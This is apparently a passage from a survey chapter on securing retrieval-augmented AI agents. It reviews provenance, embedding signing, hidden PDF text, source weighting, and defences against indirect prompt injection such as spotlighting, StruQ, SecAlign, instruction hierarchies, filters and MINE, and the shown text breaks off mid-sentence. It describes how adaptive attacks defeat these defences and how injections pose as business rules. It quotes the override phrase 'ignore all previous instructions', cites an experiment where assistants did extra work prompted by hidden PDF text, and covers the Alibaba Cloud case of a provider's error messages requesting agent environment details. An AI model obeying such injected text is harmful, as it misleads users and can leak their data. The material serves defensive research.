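The harness can log which chunks each answer used. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of controls on AI systems in operation, reports that four large vendors, including Amazon, OpenAI and Google, offer products that track retrieved sources and citations. None of these products provides cryptographic proof of where the stored documents came from. The model writes the citations itself, so when they differ from the software's log of what it retrieved, the log is better evidence.

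### What a signature proves

A publisher signs a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the check succeeds, the publisher signed exactly this file and it has not changed since, provided that nobody has stolen the private key and the reader has the right public key. The file can still be wrong or harmful. A museum could sign a timetable with a misprint in it, and a dishonest supplier could sign an inflated invoice.

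Signing is already common in other fields. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) lists sigstore, which developers use to sign software, and the C2PA standard, which attaches a signed editing history to images, video and audio. The paper applies the idea to embeddings with a scheme that signs each vector together with its source text and the name of the model that produced it.

Embeddings need this protection because the search system ranks chunks by their vectors, while people review the text. Publishers often ship vectors with the text because computing them is slow on a small device. In an earlier study by Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 950 passages took about 29 minutes. A dishonest publisher could pair harmless text with a vector that does not match it, causing the system to return the chunk for the wrong questions. The signature would still be valid because the publisher signed both the text and the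 vector.

The receiving device can recompute each vector from the text and compare the two. Recomputed vectors rarely match exactly, because different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the device has to allow some tolerance. It accepts a shipped vector *v* for text *t* if

$$\cos(v, f(t)) \geq \tau$$

where *f* is the embedding model and *τ* is the threshold. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis show that this tolerance can be enough to change the ranking. Let *m*(*q*) be the angle by which the right document leads its closest rival for question *q*. An attacker who controls the vectors can push the rival into first place whenever

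$$m(q) < \arccos \tau$$

These leads were small in the five document collections they tested. They also derived a realistic threshold by comparing a full-precision and a compressed version of a small embedding model. At that threshold, 98 to 100 per cent of questions were exposed. On a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, an attack within the threshold lowered the share of correct answers from 75 to 39 per cent.

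Their remedy is to compare the vectors in coarsely rounded form and then keep the device's own version, so the publisher cannot choose any of its values. The method accepted every honestly computed vector in their samples. A company that computes all its own embeddings mostly avoids the problem, as long as outsiders cannot write to its vector store.

A text can be unsafe even when its vectors are correct. In the earlier study, a pack with a valid signature but poisoned content passed every check the device made.

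### What a person sees and what a parser extracts

A reviewer who approves a document has usually looked at the page, but the agent receives whatever the parser extracts. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, describes a small experiment on this difference, using two PDFs of an algebra quiz. They looked identical on screen and in print, with five problems and an optional challenge, but one also had a sixth problem and several notes addressed to AI systems in its text layer, which software reads. Claude and Codex each received both files, in separate sessions, with a request for a complete answer sheet.

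Both assistants solved the sixth problem when it was in the text layer, and both mentioned that it was missing from the printed page. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness. Neither carried out the other hidden requests, such as one to name the assistant's provider and version. The assistants resisted the text that looked like an attack but did extra work because of an item that looked ordinary. Howard ran each model once on each file, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

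A store can guard against such differences by comparing the extracted text with the page as a person would see it. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) does this for PDFs and web pages. It first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble known prompts, such as a request for a positive review. For each one, it makes an image of the part of the page where the passage should appear and reads the text in that image with optical character recognition (OCR). It treats any words in the extracted passage that are missing from the OCR result as hidden. The comparison works the same way whether the author used white letters, tiny type or another trick.

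The tool raised three alarms, all false, on 3,257 papers accepted at a machine learning conference. It also found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that Murray had collected, mostly CVs and research papers. Checking a conference paper took an average of 68 seconds on a laptop, which would be slow for a page fetched during a conversation but is reasonable for a document that enters a store once.

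The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it sounds because Murray found most of the 113 documents by searching for stock phrases such as "ignore all previous instructions", which is also on the tool's list of suspicious phrases. The tool would probably have missed the quiz's sixth problem, which reads like ordinary algebra, because it makes the comparison only for passages that already look suspicious. Comparing every passage would catch the problem, but it would require more processing and produce more false alarms from misread characters.

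The original file contains evidence that the extracted text lacks, such as where each word sits and how the page displays it. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested how much this evidence helps detect hidden instructions. They generated 29,322 PDFs and hid instructions in a third of them. Their best detector, which combined the file's structure with its words, correctly classified 95.9 per cent of a set of 1,946 files, half of them harmless files built from the same originals as the attacks. PromptGuard, a filter that received only the extracted text, missed many of the attacks, and detectors that used only the structure were also weak.

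These results come from one-page, program-generated documents, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian warn that the results don't establish how well the detector would work on real files. A simple word-frequency model scored perfectly but failed their checks for shortcuts, which suggests that a detector can easily learn the quirks of a test set.

Hidden text also has legitimate uses. Many scanned documents have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and screen readers depend on such text. A mismatch between a document's text and what appears on the page is therefore a reason to hold the document for review rather than proof of an attack. Until the review is finished, the document store can leave the hidden text out and index the words that appear on the page.

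### Weighting documents by source

Once the store has a reliable record of each source, the ranking can use it. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply the similarity between the query and the document by a weight for the type of source:

$$\text{score}(q,d) = \text{sim}(q,d) \times \lambda(s)$$

Here *q* is the query, *d* is the document and *λ*(*s*) is the weight for source type *s*. They set the weights by hand, from 0.95 for peer-reviewed research and 0.90 for government sources down to 0.40 for user-generated text and 0.30 for AI-generated text. The formula reverses the order of the two documents about the museum's Sunday opening:

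| Document | Similarity | Source type | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post: opens at noon | 1.00 | User-generated | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Museum's page: opens at ten | 0.87 | Organisation report | 0.70 | 0.61 |

The museum's page now ranks first. But if the agent retrieves two documents, the model still receives the times given in both. If the stranger gets the forum post labelled as an organisation's report, the post's score rises to 0.70 and it ranks first again.

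A single weight per source type can also favour the wrong source. Suppose the city government's website has an outdated copy of the museum's hours, in the same words except for the time. The copy would score 0.87 × 0.90, or 0.78, and outrank the museum on its own opening time. Setting weights by both subject and source could avoid this, but someone would have to set many more of them.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the formula on 120 health documents with ten queries. The system retrieved fifteen candidates by similarity, then reordered them and kept five. Precision at five, the share of those five documents that were relevant, rose from 0.48 to 0.72. A document counted as relevant if it was on the right topic, so the gain doesn't show that the retrieved documents were more accurate.

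The result for false documents was much weaker. The collection included ten documents with misleading medical claims, all labelled as AI-generated or user-generated. They held 16 of the 50 top-five places before weighting and 14 after. Their number fell for four queries, stayed the same for four and rose for two. A low weight removes a document from the top five only if five other candidates score higher, and on some topics there were apparently too few. Because there were so few queries, the researchers did no significance test and call the results exploratory.

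Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon also assume that the metadata, the labels stored with each document, can be used to identify bad sources, so the weighting depends on how accurately documents are labelled when they are added. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about the weights could give a false document a respectable label and avoid the penalty.

### Scores given in advance and scores from a model

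Where there is no reliable record, a language model can estimate how credible a text is. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, tested their system with both kinds of score, which shows roughly how much accurate source information is worth. The system breaks documents into short statements such as "Donald Duck, creation year, 1934", and ranks each one by

$$R = \alpha \, \Phi + (1-\alpha)\, \eta$$

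where Φ is the statement's similarity to the query, *η* is its credibility score, and *α* is set to 0.4. A language model then links the best statements into a chain of evidence. The test questions require facts from several documents, and the researchers planted one false document for each question.

In the "ideal" setting, every Wikipedia document had a credibility score of 10 and every planted document had a score of 1. In the other setting, the language model GLM-4-Flash assigned scores from 0 to 10. The table shows the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that were exactly correct on three question sets.

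| Method | Credibility scores | HotPotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, nothing planted | None | 49.9 | 23.5 | 18.9 |
| Ordinary RAG | None | 19.3 | 12.5 | 3.3 |
| Document scores written into the prompt | Given in advance | 48.4 | 30.7 | 20.1 |
| Document scores written into the prompt | From a model | 38.5 | 23.4 | 15.3 |
| ReliableRAG | Given in advance | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
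| ReliableRAG | From a model | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

Writing perfect scores into the prompt undid nearly all the damage on HotPotQA. Replacing them with scores from a model lowered this simple method's result by about ten points and ReliableRAG's by about thirteen, which left ReliableRAG, the more elaborate system, less than two points ahead. On that question set, the accuracy of the scores mattered more than how the system used them. Jiang and colleagues present the setting with perfect scores as an upper bound, since no real store has a label that separates true documents from false ones without error.

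They also measured how well GLM-4-Flash could tell planted text from genuine text. It scored a randomly chosen genuine document above a randomly chosen planted one about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For single statements the figure was 67 per cent, partly because planted documents also contain true statements, which deserve high scores. GLM-4-Flash had also written the planted documents, so the figures may differ for text from another author. In a reduced version of the system, a newer evaluator, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, raised the share of correct HotPotQA answers from 34.4 to 41.3 per cent.

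Better models should narrow the gap further for well-known facts. But the evaluator is instructed to judge each statement from its own knowledge and reasoning, which helps little with recent events or private facts. A source label works for these too, although it cannot show that a normally reliable source has made a mistake, which a knowledgeable model can sometimes detect.

### When a known source addresses the agent

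Even a correctly identified source can send text that the agent should not obey. In early December 2026, a developer reported that routine queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool had started to return error messages written for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages requested the computer's login name and public IP address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's task, instructions and tools. The queries required none of this information.

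Alibaba Cloud confirmed that it had sent the messages and called them a security countermeasure. It said a high rate of calls through an AI agent had triggered an automatic policy, which blocked the calls and returned a prompt with questions about the environment in which the task was running. This was meant to separate suspicious automated traffic from ordinary use, and the company said it would use the answers only for security. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts and to apply them only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

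The explanation is incomplete, because the developer could also trigger the prompt with a single request if it was labeled as coming from the official tool. The service may have flagged the account after earlier, heavier use, but The Hacker News could not confirm this. The developer supplied none of the information, and there is no evidence that any agent did. The company has not said whether it received any.

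Before the company's statement, the developer had checked whether someone else was tampering with the connection. The server presented a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's own domain, which serves a connection much as a signature serves a file. The messages did come from the provider.

A check of origin would therefore have let these messages through, and a ranking by source would probably have weighted the provider's own tool heavily. In the trust map for a workplace agent, a supplier is a good source of evidence about its own products but may not instruct the agent. Alibaba Cloud was entitled to refuse the calls and report the reason, but it was up to the user to decide whether to hand over the agent's instructions in return.

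## Marking and filtering instructions hidden in documents

Because even a known source can send improper requests, as Alibaba Cloud did, builders also try to keep the model from obeying instructions in the text it retrieves. They can mark the text, train the model to treat it as data, scan it for instructions, or pass on only the passages relevant to the user's question. Most of these methods date from 2024 or earlier and did well against the simple attacks of the time. Since 2025, researchers have tested them on agents that use tools and against attackers who adapt to the defence, and the methods have done much worse.

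### Marking retrieved text

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed changing how retrieved text looks so that the model can tell it from the rest of the prompt. Their simplest version, delimiting, puts markers before and after the document and tells the model not to obey any instructions between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character, so that the model receives "The^museum^is^open^on^Sunday". Encoding converts the whole document into a code such as base64, which represents text as letters, digits and a few symbols, and the model decodes it as it works.

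Delimiters mark only the edges of a document, whereas datamarking and encoding mark every word. An attacker who learns what the delimiters are can also imitate them. With datamarking, the software can delete the marking character from incoming text before adding its own marks, which removes any that an attacker has inserted.

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft tested three ways of marking documents on 1,000 synthetic examples, each containing an instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the unmarked documents, between 50 and 60 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and simply telling the model not to obey the document made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1 per cent, and encoding cut it to zero. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo made mistakes in decoding, so encoding made it much worse at ordinary language tasks. GPT-4 handled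 encoded text well. The researchers recommended using at least datamarking and advised against delimiters.

Later tests have often used delimiters anyway. *RAISED* (2026) wraps each tool response in a pair of markers, following an implementation from the AgentDojo benchmark, and *INFUSE* (2026) uses markers that also label where the text came from. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026), delimiters reduced attack success only from 26.5 to 23.3 per cent for the open model gpt-oss-120b and from 29.8 to 25.1 per cent for Qwen3 32B, but from 22.2 to 13.2 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Repeating the user's request after the retrieved text, known as sandwiching, worked better on all three models, leaving success rates of 12 to 17 per cent.

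Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a version of spotlighting that spreads markers throughout the retrieved text in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. It helped Gemini 2.0 only slightly. A warning placed after the retrieved text, at the end of the prompt, worked much better than a description of prompt injection placed before the text. But the warning told the model not to reveal private information, so it would interfere when a user wanted the agent to share some.

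*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) then tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching. A program that repeatedly revised its attack based on the results succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Participants in the researchers' competition also found 265 working attacks on spotlighting. The spotlighting in this test used delimiters, so the result doesn't show how well encoding would work.

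### Training a model to ignore instructions in data

Marking depends on the model following a written rule about the marks. Training can teach it the rule directly. In the system described by Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, a developer sends the prompt and the data separately. A front-end program deletes anything in the data that resembles the system's separators, then joins the two parts with separator tokens reserved for that purpose. The researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data. For each, training minimises

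$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(y_w \mid x)$$

where *x* is the whole input, including any planted instruction, and *y*_w is the answer to the real prompt. The loss falls as the model gives that answer a higher probability.

StruQ's front end resembles a parameterised query, since the data cannot contain the real separator between instructions and data. Once the data reaches the model, only training keeps the model from following instructions in it. StruQ cut the success rate of every handwritten attack tested to under 2 per cent. An automated attack that uses the model's internal calculations to choose its words still succeeded 58 per cent of the time on a Llama model, compared with 97 per cent without StruQ.

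StruQ's training gives the model the right answer but never an example of the wrong one. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, added the wrong answer, *y*_l, which is the reply an attacker would want. Their method uses direct preference optimisation, a standard way to train a model to prefer one answer over another:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log r_w - \log r_l)\big)$$

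Here *r*_w is the probability that the model being trained gives the right answer *y*_w, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and *r*_l is the same ratio for the wrong answer *y*_l. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *β* controls the strength of the preference. The loss falls when the right answer gains probability relative to the wrong one. Handwritten attacks on SecAlign models never succeeded, and automated ones mostly had success rates below 10 per cent.

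Some of the same researchers later found a problem that had not shown up in SecAlign's first tests. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, explain that SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In an agent, the last instruction is often the user's request. One model trained this way returned an empty reply when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

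The remedy was to put about half of the planted instructions at the start of the data. This raised the share of AgentDojo tasks that Llama 3.3 70B completed from 15.5 per cent to 84.5 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent for the untrained version. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 1.9 per cent of the time, down from 14.7 per cent without the defence. Training on answers from the original Llama model gave better protection than training on answers from the more capable GPT-5, probably because the model did not also have to learn another model's style.

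None of these defences withstood the adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2 to 96 per cent, and their attack on StruQ worked in every case they tried. Most of the successful attack texts imitated instructions from the system's operator, although they were in the part of the input reserved for data.

Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked against an earlier model, each paired with a safe response. The success rate of attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 fell from 92 to 18 per cent on 1,799 prompts. Shi and colleagues then built new attacks against Gemini 2.5 itself, and the training's effect varied widely. The strongest method's success rate fell from 99.8 to 53.6 per cent in an email test, but only from 100 to 94.6 per cent in a calendar test. Another method fell from 98.6 per cent to zero in the same calendar test.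 Shi and colleagues suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater general ability offset part of the gain, because models that are better at following instructions can be easier to attack.

### Ranking the sources of instructions

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the developer's system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool output. They split requests with compatible parts, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, across these levels and trained the model to follow every part. When instructions conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as if it had never read the lower-ranking one. They trained it to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. The trained model resisted attacks much better, including attacks unlike those in its training, but it sometimes refused harmless requests.

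OpenAI later added developer messages as a level between system and user. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the four-level ranking exactly. Let *B*ᵢ₋₁ be the replies that the higher roles still allow, and *C*ᵢ the replies that satisfy role *i*. Then

$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

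An instruction from a lower role narrows the choice of responses if it is compatible with the instructions from higher roles, and otherwise has no effect. Suppose the user asks for the museum's opening hours, and a tool result includes a visitor's comment requesting the answer in rhyme. A rhyming reply with the correct hours satisfies both requests, so the formula, taken literally, requires the answer to rhyme. A developer who doesn't want this can add a system instruction not to follow requests in tool results.

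To train this behaviour, Guo and colleagues used simple tasks that a short program can grade, such as including a given word in the reply. Because the tasks are easy, a failure can be attributed to poor ranking of instructions. Grading by program also avoids using an AI judge, whose errors the model could learn to exploit. A second model wrote the conflicting messages and revised them against the current version of the model being trained. Training raised GPT-5 mini's average robustness over sixteen tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and its robustness against people who adapted their attacks from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. In chat, the share of comparisons it won against OpenAI's older o1 fell from 71 to 66 per cent.

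The result with human attackers is among the better ones for any training method, because those attackers could adjust their attacks. They still succeeded about one time in eight, and the test covered conflicts between roles in general, not only instructions hidden in documents.

A ranking also needs correct labels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to respect roles will give more weight to any text with a privileged label, so a labelling mistake creates a security vulnerability. Wallace and colleagues rank the model's own output above tool output. If the harness saves a summary of a web page as model output, any request from the page that remains in the summary is ranked higher than it was as tool output.

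Instruction hierarchies are also coarse. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no earlier published recipe trains more than three or four levels, and proposes five. In a typical workplace agent, text from colleagues, suppliers and strangers all arrives as tool output, so a four-level ranking cannot separate a colleague with delegated authority from someone who left a comment on a website.

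### Scanning text before the model reads it

A classifier can inspect outside text before it reaches the agent. *INFUSE* tests a setup in which a guard model checks each piece of text for an attempt to override instructions, and the software replaces any flagged piece with a fixed notice. Many such filters are small language models fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks. A perplexity filter instead flags text that a language model finds improbable, such as the odd strings of characters that some automated attacks produce. TaskTracker, one of the filters in *LLMail-Inject* (2025), detects a change of task by comparing a model's internal activity before and after it reads a document.

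When Shi and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag 1 per cent of harmless texts, their best attack still succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. Perplexity filters detect improbable text, which attacks in fluent English don't contain.

Fine-tuned classifiers catch more attacks, but they can make agents complete far fewer ordinary tasks. In the tests of tool result parsing, a detector based on the small language model DeBERTa cut attack success to between 4 and 6 per cent. With no attack present, it lowered Qwen3 32B's share of completed tasks from 83.5 to 37.1 per cent, and gpt-oss-120b's from 61.9 to 39.2 per cent.

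Nasr and colleagues tested four classifiers and got past three of them more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth 71 per cent of the time. Their program received each classifier's verdict and confidence score after every attempt, which is more feedback than most outside attackers would have. They found that combining several filters did not solve the problem.

A second model can instead rewrite the retrieved text to remove anything that sounds like a command. *PARSE* (2026) objects that rewriting also changes legitimate official language, which matters in fields such as law and medicine. The rewriter in *INFUSE* keeps numbers unchanged, as most tasks require, so it would also preserve a fraudster's bank account number.

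Ahmed and colleagues combined three layers: a filter on the user's message, a ranking by source when the software builds the prompt, and a check on the model's reply. On 5,080 samples, the combination cut attack success from 71.4 to 11.3 per cent, while the best single layer cut it to about 39 per cent. The combination wrongly flagged 4.8 per cent of harmless inputs. Because the samples were fixed, the test provides little evidence of how well the defence would work against an attacker who knows all three layers.

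### Hidden instructions on the open web

A filter's usefulness depends partly on how many hostile documents it will receive. In April 2026, Google reported on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers searched for typical phrases such as "if you are an AI", then used Gemini to classify each passage as a genuine injection attempt or part of the page's subject, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, and many came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection.

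The genuine cases included pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. One page was designed to lure agents to another that would never finish loading. A small number of cases were meant to steal data, and several were meant to make an agent delete the files on its user's computer. Google found little sophistication in these cases, and many of the people who wrote them seemed to be experimenting. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying counts. The search also left out most social media.

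Researchers at the security company Forcepoint reported similar findings at about the same time, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. They found attempts at payment fraud, including one with the full details of a PayPal transaction. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint thought the same wording on several domains suggested organised tools.

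*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out. The researchers searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl for 3,963 telltale phrases and added results from two services that scan internet servers. They confirmed 15,387 of the 31,206 matches as instructions meant for an AI system, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the confirmed instructions.

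| Apparent purpose | Confirmed instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source, review or job applicant | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or system prompts | 13 |

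One instruction could have several purposes, so the rows add up to more than the total. In Common Crawl, site operators had written about 81 per cent of the instructions. Much of what the researchers found is therefore a dispute between these operators and the companies that collect their content, rather than an attack on an agent's user.

About 70 per cent of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display, such as comments in the code. Khodayari and colleagues also had 13 models summarise pages containing the instructions. The instructions worked in at most 8 per cent of attempts when the model received plain text, and in between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent when it received a format that preserved the page's structure. Converting a page to plain text removes clues that help the model recognise an instruction as out of place.

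### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if hostile documents are rare. As an illustration, suppose that one document in 10,000 is hostile, and that a filter detects 99 per cent of hostile documents and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. A million documents then give these results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 99 | 1 | 100 |
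| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged document is hostile:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.99 \times 0.0001}{0.99 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0098$$

Only about one alarm in a hundred is real. Checking all 10,098 alarms at two minutes each would take a person about 337 hours. True and false alarms would be equally common only if the filter wrongly flagged about one harmless document in 10,000. Published filters have much higher false-alarm rates. The classifiers in *LLMail-Inject*, for example, were set to keep the rate below 5 per cent, which in this illustration could mean almost 50,000 false alarms.

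Khodayari and colleagues' figures suggest that the illustration may assume too high a rate of injected instructions for ordinary web pages. They confirmed instructions on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion Common Crawl pages, or about one in 124,000. Their phrase search would have missed subtler instructions, so the true rate is higher by an unknown amount. The rate an agent encounters could also be very different, because attackers try to place text where a particular agent will retrieve it, and an inbox that accepts mail from anyone is easier to target than the web as a whole.

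A second check on the flagged documents helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates and independent mistakes, it would leave about 98 true alarms and 100 false ones. But real filters share some weaknesses, and an article that quotes a prompt injection could well set off both. Google dealt with this by having Gemini and then people check the results of its phrase search, which is practical for a study but too slow for an agent in the middle of a task.

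An agent that silently drops flagged text needs no human reviewers, but it also loses harmless documents. When it is answering questions about AI security, those are likely to be the documents it needs.

### Requests that look like ordinary business

A text filter can distinguish injections from legitimate requests only by their wording. Early injections were easy to spot because they addressed an AI system and told it to disregard its instructions. Injections that ask an assistant to forward a file, update a record or follow a new procedure are harder to spot, because legitimate business emails often ask for the same things. Suppose a purchasing manager and a thief each email an assistant, in exactly the same words, asking it to send the supplier list to an outside auditor. A filter that reads only the wording must give both emails the same score, so it can't block the thief's email without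 also blocking the manager's.

Nasr and colleagues found that many successful texts contained no obvious attempt to override the user. One presented deleting a file as a company record-keeping rule. The classifiers, which saw such texts out of context, could not have caught them without flagging many more harmless ones. *PARSE* similarly finds that a safety classifier such as Llama Guard 4 rejects openly unsafe content but cannot detect an instruction written in the style of a professional document. OpenAI observes that attackers turned to this kind of writing as models became better at resisting plain commands.

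Defenders reply that an imperfect filter is still worth having because it makes attacks harder. Shi and colleagues argue that most improvements in AI security work by increasing the effort and resources an attack takes, even though it remains possible in theory. Nasr and colleagues defeated every filter they tried, but still call filters a useful but limited part of a defence because they stop some unsophisticated attacks. Evidence from the web supports this view. If 54 templates cover 95 per cent of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found, even a simple filter could remove most of them. An attacker who has to write a believable business email also needs to know something about the company.

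The extra cost matters less when the attacker stands to gain more. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 to build a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the same text worked for many users. Google expects attackers to automate more of this work with AI agents, which will make it even cheaper. A filter may be enough to discourage an attack on an agent that only summarises web pages, but attackers have much more to gain from getting past the filter on an agent that can make payments.

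### Keeping only the relevant passages

A system can also avoid judging whether a passage is hostile and keep only what helps answer the question. Phan, Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *MINE*, published in November 2026, take this approach. Their program splits the retrieved text into passages of at least 50 characters, turns each into a vector and looks for the set of passages *C′* that maximises

$$\text{MI}(e_q, e_{C'}) - \alpha\,\text{Var}(C')$$

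The first term estimates the mutual information between the question and the set, a measure of how much one tells about the other. Phan and colleagues calculate it from the cosine similarity between the question's vector *e*_q and the average vector of the set, *e*_C′:

$$\text{MI}(e_q, e_{C'}) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1 - \text{sim}(e_q, e_{C'})^2\right)$$

A similarity of 0.8 gives about 0.51, and a similarity of 0.3 gives 0.05. The second term, Var, is the average squared distance of the passages from their centre, so it penalises a set that includes a passage on another subject. The weight *α* is 0.4.

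With *n* passages there are 2ⁿ possible sets, too many to try. The program gives every passage the same starting weight, adjusts the weights together in 20 small steps, and keeps the passages with the highest weights. It keeps five passages from a short text and 40 from a long one, with the most relevant first. The method needs no training on attacks and no extra call to a language model.

Phan and colleagues tested it on 694 questions, once with short texts and once with the same texts expanded to about 4,000 words on average. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, then the attack success rate, for Llama 3.1 70B. The results for fixed attacks are averages over five attack types.

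| Defence | Fixed attacks, short text | Fixed attacks, long text | Adaptive attack, short text | Adaptive attack, long text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 / 70.5 | 29.9 / 75.5 | 13.7 / 90.2 | 2.9 / 98.9 |
| Repeating the question | 68.2 / 29.4 | 69.9 / 25.5 | 80.0 / 16.3 | 58.5 / 39.8 |
| Trained detector | 69.0 / 0.0 | 72.1 / 0.0 | 6.2 / 0.0 | 23.2 / 0.0 |
| MINE | 91.9 / 0.6 | 89.3 / 0.4 | 85.5 / 4.8 | 65.1 / 23.2 |

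No fixed attack succeeded against MINE more than 3.31 per cent of the time on any of the three models in the study. Without an attack, MINE barely reduced accuracy, with 92.2 per cent of answers correct on short texts compared with 92.5 per cent for ordinary RAG. The trained detector blocked every attack in the table, but it blocked the adaptive attack by discarding the text that held the answer.

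The adaptive attacker knew the algorithm and all its settings, and planted two passages on the same topic as the document. This raised attack success on long texts to 23.2 per cent, probably because MINE keeps more passages from a long text, which gives the attacker more opportunity. Phan and colleagues call MINE the only usable defence under this attack, but they designed the attack themselves and reported results for only one model. Unlike Nasr and colleagues, they did not use a program that keeps searching for a better attack, so a stronger attack might succeed more than 23.2 per cent of the time.

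The approach suits specific questions about ordinary prose. Phan and colleagues warn that their way of splitting text works poorly on code and tables. A broad request such as "summarise this week's email" would give the program little basis for leaving anything out.

For the museum question, MINE would probably drop a visitor's request for rhyme, which has little to do with Sunday opening hours. But it would likely keep the forum post that says the museum opens at noon, because the post closely matches the question and is close in meaning to the museum's own timetable.

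## Detecting contradictions among retrieved documents

If a museum's timetable gives ten as the opening time on a particular Sunday and a forum post gives noon, an agent that retrieves both can notice the contradiction, which it couldn't find by checking either document alone. But the contradiction doesn't show which time is wrong, and in many pairs of documents that seem to disagree, both are correct.

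### Why documents disagree

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true of the same thing at the same time. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements in Google search results by cause, because each cause calls for a different answer. The table follows this scheme, with an example of ambiguity from *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026).

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
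|---|---|---|
| Error or deceit | One page says season five of *Prison Break* premiered on 4 April 2017. Another says it came out on 30 May, the day it ended. | Answer from the reliable source and leave out the wrong date |
| Change over time | Pages of different ages count 35, 37 or 38 countries that recognise same-sex marriage. | Give the latest figure, perhaps mentioning the older ones |
| Ambiguous question | The capital of Georgia is Tbilisi or Atlanta. | Give both answers and explain which Georgia each belongs to, or ask the user |
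| Difference of opinion | Medical sources disagree about whether fasting helps people with diabetes. | Summarise the positions without taking a side |

An agent that misjudges why documents disagree gives a bad answer even if it has read every document correctly. It might present an outdated count as one side of a debate, or report only the newest opinion on a question that is still open.

Short excerpts can also seem to contradict each other when the full documents don't. Search snippets about when Toyota "first came" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. Cattan and colleagues read the full articles and found that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a first car.

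Deceit is the hardest cause of contradiction to recognise because a deceiver can imitate the other causes. For example, an email giving a stationery supplier's new bank account may report a real change or be an attempt at fraud. An agent that always prefers the newest information would accept the new account in both cases.

### Where the 25 per cent figure comes from

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) write in *ConflictScore* that retrieval returns contradictory evidence for 25 per cent of open-domain questions (those a system may answer from any source), even when the question is unambiguous. The figure comes from an earlier paper with the same lead author, *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024).

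For that paper, the researchers took 1,510 questions that an existing dataset had marked as unambiguous and collected up to ten Google results for each. Paid annotators then considered each result separately and noted whether the results suggested more than one answer. If *a*ᵢ is the answer a reader would give from result *i* alone, a question counts as conflicting when

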